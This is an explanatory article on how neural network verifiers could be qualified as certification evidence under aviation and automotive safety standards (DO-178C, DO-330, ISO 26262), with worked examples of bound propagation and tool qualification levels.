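# Qualifying neural network verification tools for use as certification evidence

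## What a neural network verifier claims, and why the tool itself is questioned

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given region. Testing can't establish this, because the region contains far more inputs than anyone could try. Researchers have built more than a dozen verifiers, and much of the interest in them concerns aircraft, cars and other products whose makers have to justify their software before people may rely on it. An authority that accepts a verifier's result in place of other work is relying on a large piece of software that has bugs of its own. Standards for safety-critical software therefore contain rules for tools as well as for products. The main ones here are DO-330 for aviation and ISO 26262 for cars.

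The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, shows the kind of property people want to prove. Its network models an aircraft controller for avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles and speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote down properties that the network should have. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such property, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

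### The verification problem

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The usual choice of function is ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Write f for the whole chain. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the verification problem as proving that

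for all x in C, h(x) > 0, where h(x) = s(f(x)).

C is the region of inputs, and s is a function that turns the network's output into a single number that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. For an image classifier, C might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small ε, and s would be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If h stays positive throughout C, no such disturbance can change the label. In the ACAS Xu case, C is a box made of five intervals, one for each measurement.

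The verifier's statement covers only inputs in C, so any claim about a real aircraft also depends on the assumption that the real inputs stay inside C. The statement also applies only to the network in the file that the verifier reads, usually in the ONNX format. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this network is a translation of the trained one.

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the property holds for every input in C. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input x in C for which h(x) ≤ 0. Any other outcome is inconclusive, whether the tool prints "unknown", runs out of time or crashes.

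A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "violated". Soundness alone is not enough, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) surveyed the main methods in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* and classed all of them as sound but only some as complete. The incomplete methods reduce computation by over-approximating, which means computing a set that contains every output the network can produce from C and perhaps some that it can't. If this set lies inside the acceptable outputs, so do all the network's true outputs. If it doesn't, the network may produce an unacceptable output, or the approximation may be too coarse.

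### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The region is the interval [−1, 1] and the property is that the output is at most 1.5, so h(x) = 1.5 − f(x). Proving h(x) > 0 shows that the output is strictly less than 1.5, which is slightly stronger than the property requires. A person can quickly see that f(x) is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 on this interval, but a verifier has to establish the bound from the weights alone.

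The simplest form of *bound propagation* carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. It does the reverse to find the lower limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits of its input gives the limits of its output.

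- The first neuron receives x, which lies in [−1, 1]. After ReLU the limits are [0, 1].
- The second neuron receives −x, which also lies in [−1, 1]. Again the limits are [0, 1].
- The output is the sum, with limits [0, 2].

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the result is inconclusive. The limits are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons take the same x as input. The first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they cannot both reach 1 at once.

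*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller ones. Here it divides the region at x = 0. On [−1, 0] the first neuron's input is never positive, so it outputs 0. The second outputs a value in [0, 1], so the sum is at most 1. On [0, 1] the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs a value in [0, 1], so the sum is again at most 1. The two pieces cover [−1, 1], and the sum is below 1.5 on both, so the verdict is "verified".

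Tighter bounds would have settled this example without a split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper limit of 1 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Many current verifiers propagate linear bounds of this kind and split only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

On larger networks, splitting takes most of the time. A verifier often splits on a neuron instead of on the input, treating negative and positive inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, because the ReLU is linear in each. With k undecided neurons, there can be up to 2^k combinations of cases. Good bounds rule out most of them in practice, but no known method avoids the exponential worst case. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one exists, because Sälzer and Lange proved in 2021 that reachability is NP-complete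 even for the simplest networks, a result that *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites. A complete verifier can therefore still time out on an ordinary problem.

### Why "verified" is harder to check than "violated"

If we change the property to "the output is at most 0.8", it becomes false, and a verifier might return x = 1 as a counterexample. Anyone can check this by running the network on x = 1, which gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 + 0 = 1, more than 0.8. They don't need to trust the verifier or know how it found x = 1.

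The same property is still false on the smaller region [−1, 0.5], because f(−1) = 1. If the verifier splits this region at 0 and a bug makes it lose the left-hand piece, it bounds the output only on [0, 0.5], gets an upper limit of 0.5, and returns "verified". This verdict looks the same as a correct one and comes with no input that anyone could run to check it. Random testing would soon expose the error here, since about 13% of the inputs in the region give an output above 0.8. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the failures can occupy a part of the region so small that neither sampling nor a deliberate attack finds them.

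A neural network verifier searches for an input that is in the region and breaks the property. A result of "verified" is a claim that no such input exists. Someone else can check a counterexample directly, but confirming a "verified" result from scratch requires repeating the search.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, have written this difference into their rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody generally knows the right answer to a competition problem beforehand. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that returned "violated", and the organisers run its counterexample through onnxruntime, a standard program for executing networks. Some tools omitted the network output that should have accompanied the counterexample, or gave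 one that differed from onnxruntime's. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and kept only the inputs, which were enough to check the counterexamples.

That procedure catches a false "verified" result only if some other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, no participant could falsify any instance of a benchmark built from vision transformers, a type of image network. The Marabou verifier's team reported verifying all of the instances. Zhou and colleagues report that this claim later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

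### A verifier as a piece of software

Marabou is a good example because its developers describe it part by part in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). Parsers first read the network, normally from an ONNX file, and the property, often from a VNN-LIB file. A preprocessor then simplifies the problem by merging variables that turn out to be equal and removing constants. This changes the numbering of the variables, so the preprocessor must keep a map from the old numbers to the new ones to report a counterexample correctly.

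A bounding engine comes next, with seven analyses that range from plain intervals to methods that tighten the bounds by solving an optimisation problem. It runs each time the search reaches a new case and returns the tighter bounds to the search. The search creates cases by splitting on neurons, and looks within each case for an assignment of values that satisfies all the constraints. Marabou can also pass work to Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver (a program for optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). In one mode, Marabou only preprocesses the problem and computes bounds, then passes the rest to Gurobi. At the end, Marabou reports either an assignment that violates the property or that none exists.

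Other verifiers divide the work differently but use many of the same parts. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, computes its bounds on graphics processors using the machine learning library PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software. It also calls Gurobi on some problems. Many tools also run a quick attack to look for a counterexample before starting the slower search.

How much a bug in any of these parts matters depends on the direction of the error. An upper limit that is too high slows verification or, at worst, makes the verdict inconclusive, but one that is too low, even by a rounding error, can produce a false "verified". So can a parser that misreads a weight, a search that misses a case, or an external solver that wrongly reports that no solution exists. A mistake in Marabou's map of variable numbers could instead produce a false counterexample, which running the network once would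 expose.

When a paper describes a verifier as sound, the word usually refers to the algorithm, but a certification authority has to consider the program that actually ran. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of floating-point arithmetic out of their survey. Zhou and colleagues warn that implementation errors can make even a rigorously designed verifier unsound.

### Certification credit and tool qualification

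*Certification credit* is an authority's acceptance that an activity satisfies, wholly or partly, an objective of a standard. For airborne software, the standard is DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular on the subject, *AC 20-115D*, describes its guidance as objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. One objective is that the source code conforms to the project's coding standard. Engineers can earn credit for this by reading the code or by running a code checker. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) uses the code checker as an example of a tool that earns credit for that objective only. He writes that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage such tools, provided there is assurance that they are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace.

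*Tool qualification* is the process that supplies this assurance. *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish the standards, explains when it applies. A project must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output. A tool that plays no part in showing compliance does not need to be qualified. DO-178C also defines qualification in terms of a specific airborne system, so qualifying a tool once does not qualify it for every system. The qualification level, which depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is, determines how demanding the process is.

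Aviation has already had to question tools quite similar to neural network verifiers. Astrée is a static analyser, which examines a C program without running it and tries to prove that no execution can cause a run-time error such as a division by zero or an array index out of bounds. It over-approximates what the program can do, much as bound propagation over-approximates what a network can output, so it can raise false alarms about errors that can't occur. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that after Astrée's developers specialised it for one family of Airbus control programs, it analysed 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms. An engineer can investigate an alarm by looking at the code it points to, but has to trust the tool when it raises none. *Fast and sound static analysis*, a page by Astrée's vendor AbsInt, claims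 that if the tool signals no errors, it has proved that there are none.

Authorities have given credit for tools of this general kind. When Souyris and colleagues wrote, Airbus was still validating Astrée's proofs for future use, but it had already qualified three other formal tools under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. One proved properties of C functions, and the other two computed bounds on execution time and memory use. The first supported a practice called unit proof. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), unit proof replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. The evidence behind a qualification can be fairly modest. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kit* consists of a specification of what the tool must do in its operational context and test cases to show that it does so. NASA has also published the material from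 simulated qualifications of two formal tools, the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analysis engine CodeHawk, to help applicants and authorities.

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, also requires an applicant to give evidence that a formal tool's underlying method is sound. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), the record of a seminar of tool builders and certification experts, notes that a method may be sound for one kind of problem and unsound for another, and that avionics developers can't realistically build the argument without specialist help. The organisers also warned that if qualification costs too much, developers will stop using tools that would improve their software, and that holding formal tools to a higher standard than other tools could do more harm than good.

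Projects can avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output instead, and most do this for the compiler, which translates source code into the program that flies. Moy and Ledinot explain that trust in a compiler can come from examining either the compiler or its output, and that examining the compiler is rare because of the effort involved. Tests of the finished program exercise the compiler's output anyway. A neural network verifier's output can also be checked when the verdict is "violated", by running the counterexample. A "verified" verdict alone can't be checked this way, so either somebody has to examine the verifier, or the verifier has to produce more evidence, such as a proof certificate, which lets a smaller program confirm the result without repeating the search.

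## How DO-330 and ISO 26262 would classify a neural network verifier

A project that relies on a tool has to classify it before deciding how much evidence to produce about it. For aircraft, DO-330 lists the evidence for each level, and DO-178C gives the rules for choosing the level. Pothon explains that the committee wrote DO-330 for use in any industry, so each industry's own standard has to adopt it and define the criteria for choosing a level.

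In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C's criteria and DO-330 together as a way to qualify tools. An applicant may propose a different method, but it must give an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the specific product.

### The three criteria in DO-178C

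The criteria depend on what an error in the tool could do to the software. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, sets them out as follows:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. The usual example is a program that generates source code from a design model.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could fail to detect an error, if the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other process. That process may be another verification process or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
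- Criterion 3 covers any other tool that could fail to detect an error within its intended use.

DO-178C then combines the criterion with the software level. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, level B to a hazardous one, level C to a major one and level D to a minor one. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, reproduces the resulting table of Tool Qualification Levels (TQLs), which run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

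| Tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and replaces another process) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 (could miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier normally falls under criterion 2 or 3, because it examines a network and doesn't change it. But if engineers copied the output limits that a verifier had computed into a monitor that runs on the aircraft, those limits would be part of the airborne software. Criterion 1 would then apply, and at level A the verifier would need TQL-1.

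### One verifier, two claims

Suppose a network on an aircraft classifies images of runways, and the verification plan includes a robustness check. For each of 1,000 reference images, the label must stay the same when every pixel changes by up to some small ε. Engineers run a verifier on all 1,000 problems, and nobody checks the "verified" verdicts. Because the applicant claims credit only for this check, Criterion 3 applies, and the verifier needs TQL-5 at every software level.

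Now suppose the applicant also drops a set of tests that would have run the finished software on noisy images, arguing that the verifier has already proved the network robust to noise. The verifier and its verdicts have not changed, but the applicant is now using them to justify leaving out a different activity, so criterion 2 applies, and at levels A and B the verifier needs TQL-4. The same would apply if the applicant used the verdicts to justify not building a runtime monitor, since that removes a development process.

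Lawford gives a similar example from conventional software, in which engineers prove that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then say they no longer need unit tests. According to Pothon, the level is higher because DO-178C relies on several verification activities, each of which catches errors that the others miss. A criterion 2 claim removes one of these activities. In the runway example, the dropped tests might have exposed a false "verified" verdict. They would also have exercised the compiled software, which the verifier does not check because it reads only the network file.

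Qualifying a tool at TQL-4 takes substantially more work than at TQL-5. Lawford cites a count of 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 38 at TQL-4. Most of the extra ones come from the need for detailed requirements for the tool itself. At TQL-5 an applicant mainly has to state what the tool must do for the project and show that it does so. At TQL-4, as Pothon explains, the requirements must describe every function in the tool, including those the project doesn't use, and somebody must verify that the tool complies with them. Marabou's requirements would be long because they would have to cover its seven bounding analyses and its optional use of Gurobi.

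Pothon says that applicants who can't produce the TQL-4 evidence may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 if they limit the credit to the data that the tool directly verifies. In the runway example, they would have to put the noisy-image tests back in the plan. At levels A and B, the TQL therefore depends on the credit that applicants claim, and they can compare the cost of the tests with the cost of the extra qualification work before choosing.

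An earlier qualification may not support the larger claim. DO-178B put all verification tools in one category. If a company qualified a verification tool under DO-178B, EASA lets it keep using the old process where TQL-5 is enough, but expects it to requalify the tool under DO-330 where the new use requires TQL-4.

A verifier needs no qualification if engineers use it only to look for counterexamples, confirm each one by running the network, and claim nothing when it finds none. The verifier then replaces no required activity, and someone checks every output the project relies on.

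### Tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262

Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 covers tools. It applies when an activity that the standard requires relies on a tool working correctly and nobody examines or verifies the relevant output. The project then makes two judgements, which Lawford quotes from the standard.

*Tool impact* (TI) describes whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. The class is TI1 if there is an argument that it could do neither, and TI2 otherwise.

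*Tool error detection* (TD) rates the project's confidence that something will prevent the malfunction or detect the resulting erroneous output. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and all other cases give TD3.

Together they give the Tool Confidence Level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Validas, a company that sells tool qualification services, points out that TCL1 means the project mustn't rely on the tool's output without checking it, not that the tool is of high quality. If the checking is slow or expensive, it can cost more than qualifying the tool.

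For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four methods of qualification. Which of them it highly recommends depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the requirement at stake, which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding:

| Method | Highly recommended at TCL2 | Highly recommended at TCL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
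| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
| Development to a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

At the remaining ASILs, the standard recommends each method less strongly. A good record of past use therefore matters most where the risk is lowest. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, examines the most demanding case, a TCL3 tool for an ASIL D requirement, and concludes that a company should validate the tool, show that its developers followed a safety standard, or do both.

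The TCL applies to a particular use of the tool, as the TQL does in aviation. Guo gives the example of a simulator, which is TI1 if engineers run it only for a quick look at a network that they will later verify fully on the real hardware, and TI2 if it replaces part of that verification. Likewise, a neural network verifier is TI1 if engineers use it during training to find weak spots, and TI2 once they count its "verified" verdicts as evidence that the network is ready for release.

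### What would catch a false "verified"?

For a verifier, the difficult part is judging TD. Suppose a network recognises pedestrians in camera images, and a bug makes the verifier return "verified" for an image with a nearby counterexample. The project team has to identify which later activity would reveal the mistake.

Accuracy tests run the network on other photographs, so they don't cover small disturbances of this one. Tests on the car's own computer mostly show that the network behaves there as it did on the engineers' machines. Road tests would help only if the camera recorded one of the disturbed images that the network mislabels and somebody then connected the wrong label with the verifier's verdict.

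An adversarial attack has a better chance of exposing a false verdict, because it searches the right region. But many verifiers run their own attack first, so the false verdicts that remain tend to come from problems where one attack has already failed. A second attack of the same kind may well fail too. In the 2023 competition, no other tool found a counterexample to Marabou's unsound verdicts on vision transformers.

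Random testing depends heavily on how many inputs the network has. If a fraction *p* of the region breaks the property, then *N* independent random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the property fails when every input is in the upper half of its range. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, these failures fill 1/32 of the region, and 100 random tests have about a 96% chance of finding one. With 50 inputs, still far fewer than the many thousands in a camera image, they fill less than one part in 10^15 of the region, and a billion random tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding one.

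A rating better than TD3 is hard to justify for the pedestrian network, so the verifier is TCL3. For a densely tested network with five inputs, a project could reasonably argue for TD2 and TCL2, although the tests could also miss a violation in a very thin region of the input space.

Guo suggests that a project can move a tool from TD3 to TD1 by testing more. Guo's example is TensorFlow, a library for training networks. With 500 test images, a project might not notice that training had gone wrong, but with many more it probably would, and the tool would drop to TCL1. This is plausible for a training tool, since many of its faults would make the network worse on ordinary images. The argument doesn't carry over to a verifier, whose mistakes can concern tiny input regions that contain no ordinary images.

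Validas draws the same distinction. It says training tools are often TCL1, provided that robust and independent checks follow, while verification tools typically need TCL3 because their errors can hide real defects in the network. Both companies have a commercial interest here, but the reasoning follows from the definitions. As a result, a project that classifies its training tool as TCL1 because a verifier will check the network afterwards relies more heavily on the verifier.

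How much a project claims from the verifier's proof also matters under ISO 26262, although the standard has no separate criterion for it. If a project with a five-input network drops its dense tests because the verifier has proved the property, it can no longer justify TD2, and the verifier moves from TCL2 to TCL3.

### Adding a proof checker or a second verifier

A project can improve the verifier's TD rating by adding a step to catch the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier writes a proof certificate with each "verified" verdict, and a proof checker confirms every certificate before anyone uses the verdict. If the checker is dependable, a false verdict will almost certainly fail this check. The verifier is then rated TD1, which makes it TCL1, so it needs no qualification.

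The project now depends on the checker, which could accept a bad certificate, and the tests that would have missed the verifier's mistake would also miss the checker's. The checker is therefore TI2 and probably TD3, which would make it TCL3, but it should be a much smaller program to qualify than the verifier. In aviation, the verifier would need no qualification because the checker verifies its output, and the checker would need TQL-5 if the applicant claimed only the robustness check. DO-330 has guidance on using a qualified tool in this way.

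The certificate also has to cover parsing errors, not only search errors. If the verifier misreads a weight from the ONNX file and the certificate records only the search, even a flawless checker will confirm a proof about the wrong network. The project would have TD1 for search errors and TD3 for parser errors, and the verifier as a whole would be rated TD3 because the error that is hardest to detect determines the overall rating.

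Another verifier, the Tabular Expression Toolbox, checks whether a table of requirements covers every case without overlaps. It sends each question to two separate provers, PVS and CVC3. Lawford classified this use as TCL2, based on a tentative rating of TD2, and judged that the toolbox needed qualification but the provers did not. Both provers receive their questions from the same internal copy of the table, so an error in that copy would carry into both checks.

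Two neural network verifiers might read the same faulty ONNX file, parse it with the same library and call the same version of Gurobi. Agreement between their results would be good evidence against an error in either tool's search, but weak evidence against an error in anything they share. Aviation standards do not settle how much a second tool should reduce the qualification work.

### Where the two regimes disagree

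The table below applies both sets of rules to the uses discussed so far. The classifications are inferences from the wording of the standards, and an authority or assessor could reach different ones.

| Use of the verifier | DO-178C, levels A and B | DO-178C, levels C and D | ISO 26262, image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding counterexamples, no credit for "verified" | Not qualified | Not qualified | TCL1 |
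| Automating a robustness check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TCL3 |
| Same check, with other tests dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TCL3 |
| Automating a robustness check, with a proof checker | Verifier not qualified, checker TQL-5 | Verifier not qualified, checker TQL-5 | Verifier TCL1, checker TCL3 |

The second row shows the main disagreement. A verifier that automates a robustness check gets the least strict level in aviation and the strictest in cars. DO-178C is much stricter about tools that can insert an error than about tools that can only miss one. A false "verified" verdict can't insert an error into the network, so the verifier gets the least strict TQL. ISO 26262 classifies both kinds of tool as TI2 and bases the TCL on how likely the tool's error is to be detected. Because a false verdict is very hard to notice, the verifier gets the strictest TCL.

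Lawford found the same reversal with other tools, in an analysis he describes as preliminary. The Tabular Expression Toolbox can also generate code, and he classified that use as TQL-1 for the most critical software but only TCL1, because he was highly confident that an error in the output would be detected. He classified QuantUM, a safety analysis tool built on model checkers, as TQL-5 and TCL3.

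TQLs and TCLs measure different things, so TCL3 doesn't necessarily mean more work than TQL-5. In aviation, the criticality of the product helps determine the TQL, whereas in ISO 26262 the ASIL doesn't change the TCL and affects only the choice of qualification methods.

There is a good argument that aviation's classification, TQL-5, is too lenient for neural networks. TQL-5 makes sense when a tool replaces one check and the other checks still work. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how several of the other checks stop working for neural networks. Engineers can't trace a network's weights back to individual requirements, as they can with lines of code. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, provides almost no information, because a single test can exercise every neuron. If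 those checks catch few errors, more depends on the robustness check, and an authority would have reason to ask for more than the table requires.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, use a simpler scheme with three classes. Tools that can't affect the executable software are T1, verification tools that can miss a defect but can't create one are T2, and tools whose output contributes to the executable software are T3. In Lawford's approximate mapping, criteria 2 and 3 both correspond to T2, so a neural network verifier would be T2 whatever its user claimed. IEC 61508 requires a project to assess how much it relies on each T2 or T3 tool and how the tool might fail, and then to mitigate those failures.

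### What the machine learning standards add

All these rules predate the use of neural networks in safety-critical products, and committees have been writing new standards for such networks. In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. By Validas's account, it covers at length the data used to build a network and the properties that data should have, such as accuracy and completeness. A project can use those properties to work out how a data tool might fail. The standard follows ISO 26262's approach to confidence in tools, so a verifier would still be assigned a TI, TD and TCL.

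Another standard in preparation, ISO 22440, covers functional safety and AI systems. Its draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The workshop was about tools that use AI, which most neural network verifiers don't, so the appendix may have little bearing on them.

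For aircraft, the important document is ED-324, which SAE International numbers ARP6983. It is still a draft, and will set out how to develop and assure aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

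The first issue of the new standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also begin by excluding levels A and B. In DO-178C's table, criteria 2 and 3 both give TQL-5 at levels C and D. If the new standard keeps that table, an applicant could use a verifier to justify dropping other tests without needing a higher tool qualification level. The two criteria would lead to different levels only once authorities accept networks in software at levels A and B.

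The table may not apply. A verifier checks the trained model before engineers turn it into software, and ED-324 defines the objectives for that stage. Since DO-330 leaves the criteria to each industry's standard, ED-324 could adopt DO-178C's criteria or set others. SAE International and EUROCAE's overview of the draft of ED-324 doesn't discuss tools.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one objective in EASA's guidance requires an applicant to identify the hardware and software used for training, and to qualify them if the applicant claims credit for the training process. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA similarly says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified, and that otherwise the qualification level should match the risk. Neither rule is about verifiers, but both give some indication of what to expect and are consistent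 with DO-178C. More specific rules may follow, since Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

An applicant who wants to use a verifier now has to work with the existing rules, and there are five main views on how to do so:

- Qualify an existing verifier for the specific use, as companies already do with other verification tools.
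- Build a new verifier for certification, with the requirements, design and tests that a high level demands.
- Leave the verifier unqualified, have it produce proof certificates, and qualify the proof checker.
- Run two dissimilar verifiers and accept a "verified" verdict only when both return it.
- Use verifiers to find counterexamples and claim no certification credit for "verified" verdicts.

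## Qualifying the verifier itself

The first option is to qualify an existing verifier the way companies qualify other verification tools. The applicant writes down what the project needs the tool to do, tests the tool against that list, and gives the authority the results. Researchers who build formal tools often expect something much harder. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk, contrasts the standard of assurance they imagine with the one verification tools actually have to meet.

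### The case for treating it like any other tool

A qualified tool only has to be as dependable as the process it replaces. For the runway network, that process is probably a set of tests on perturbed copies of each reference image. A verifier with an occasional bug may well miss fewer errors than those tests, so the applicant doesn't have to show that the verifier has no bugs.

The robustness check needs only TQL-5, so an applicant could download an open-source verifier and qualify it without the developer's help. Pothon explains that the committee didn't want to make qualification harder for verification tools than it had been under DO-178B. All the main TQL-5 objectives are therefore the user's responsibility, and none requires data from the tool's development.

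The requirements can also leave out functions that the project doesn't use, such as six of Marabou's seven bounding analyses.

### The documents for a hypothetical verifier

Suppose the runway network takes 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images, so it has 4,096 inputs. It has fully connected, ReLU and convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

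The package starts with the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant tells the authority how it will comply with DO-178C. The plan has to identify the verifier and the activity it automates, and give the reasons for choosing criterion 3 and TQL-5.

The Tool Operational Requirements come next. They state from the user's side what the tool must do and in what environment, and most of the effort at TQL-5 goes into writing them and testing the tool against them. This project might include the following:

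| Subject | Sample requirement |
|---|---|
| Layers | The verifier shall accept convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers. If the file contains any other kind, the verifier shall stop without a verdict. |
| Size | The verifier shall accept networks with up to 4,096 inputs and 50,000 neurons, and reject larger ones. |
| Region | The verifier shall accept a lower and an upper limit for each input, and reject the problem if any lower limit exceeds the upper one. |
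| Arithmetic | A "verified" verdict shall hold for the outputs that onnxruntime computes in 32-bit arithmetic on the project's workstation. |
| "Verified" | The verifier shall return this verdict only if h(x) > 0 for every x in C. |
| "Violated" | The verifier shall return with this verdict an input x in C for which h(x) ≤ 0. |
| Inconclusive | If the verifier runs out of time or memory, or an external solver fails, it shall return "unknown". |

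The requirement on the region guards against mistyped limits. If a lower limit exceeds the upper one, the region contains no inputs, so every property is trivially true there and a "verified" result is correct but worthless. The arithmetic requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because proofs that a verification method is sound usually assume exact real numbers, while the verifier and the network both compute with rounded ones. The applicant could write the requirement for exact arithmetic, but would then have to account for rounding somewhere else.

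The applicant then installs the verifier and records the exact version of every program involved. For a tool like α,β-CROWN, the list would include PyTorch, CUDA, the graphics driver and Gurobi.

The test cases follow from the requirements. Tiny networks are useful because a person can work out the right answer. For the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the verifier should return "verified" for an output limit of 1.5 and "violated" for 0.8. Repeating the 0.8 test on [−1, 0.5] would catch a verifier that misses the piece where x < 0. A limit of exactly 1 tests the boundary. The output never exceeds 1, but h(x) = 1 − f(x) equals 0 at x = 1, so under these requirements the verifier must not return "verified". Other tests would give the verifier an unsupported layer or an empty region, or stop the external solver partway through a run.

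DO-330 separates this verification from *validation*, which checks whether the requirements were the right ones. A verifier could pass every test and still be unsuitable because no requirement covered a layer in the runway network. Pothon describes two validation steps: reviewing the requirements against the credit the applicant claims, and running the tool in the user's environment to see whether it meets the project's needs. The Forum for Aeronautical Software issued *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) to clarify the first step.

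The applicant must also review the tool's known problems and decide whether any affect the requirements. Pothon admits that this may be difficult without data from the vendor. It may be easier with an open-source verifier, since developers often publish a list of known bugs. An analysis of Marabou, for example, would include the 2023 fault in its use of an external solver and list the modes the project would avoid. The remaining records, on version control, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, come largely from the company's normal procedures.

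### The soundness argument

If the applicant presents the verifier's work as formal analysis, the package also needs the evidence of soundness that DO-333 requires. According to AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, the applicant must ensure that the method is correctly defined, justified and appropriate for the objective. Cofer stresses that this requirement applies to the method, not the program, and that the evidence is typically peer-reviewed papers. Such evidence is easier to provide for academic verifiers, because their developers have usually published the proofs.

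For interval bound propagation with branch and bound, the proof is short. Suppose the values v entering a layer lie between the limits l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, and let b be the layer's constants. Then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ Wv + b ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight gives its smallest product at the lower limit of its input and a negative weight at the upper limit. Applying ReLU to the limits keeps them correct. The limits on the network's inputs are correct by the definition of C, and each layer passes correct limits to the next. If the final lower limit on h(x) is above 0, C contains no counterexample. When the verifier splits C, it needs this result for every piece, and the pieces together must cover C.

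This argument doesn't rule out a bug that makes the program lose a piece of C, even if its method for splitting C is correct. At TQL-5, only the tests address that risk, and they sample a limited number of problems. Cofer himself saw a mismatch between the evidence that qualification requires and the right way to establish confidence in formal tools, although he thought it was worse for tools that generate software.

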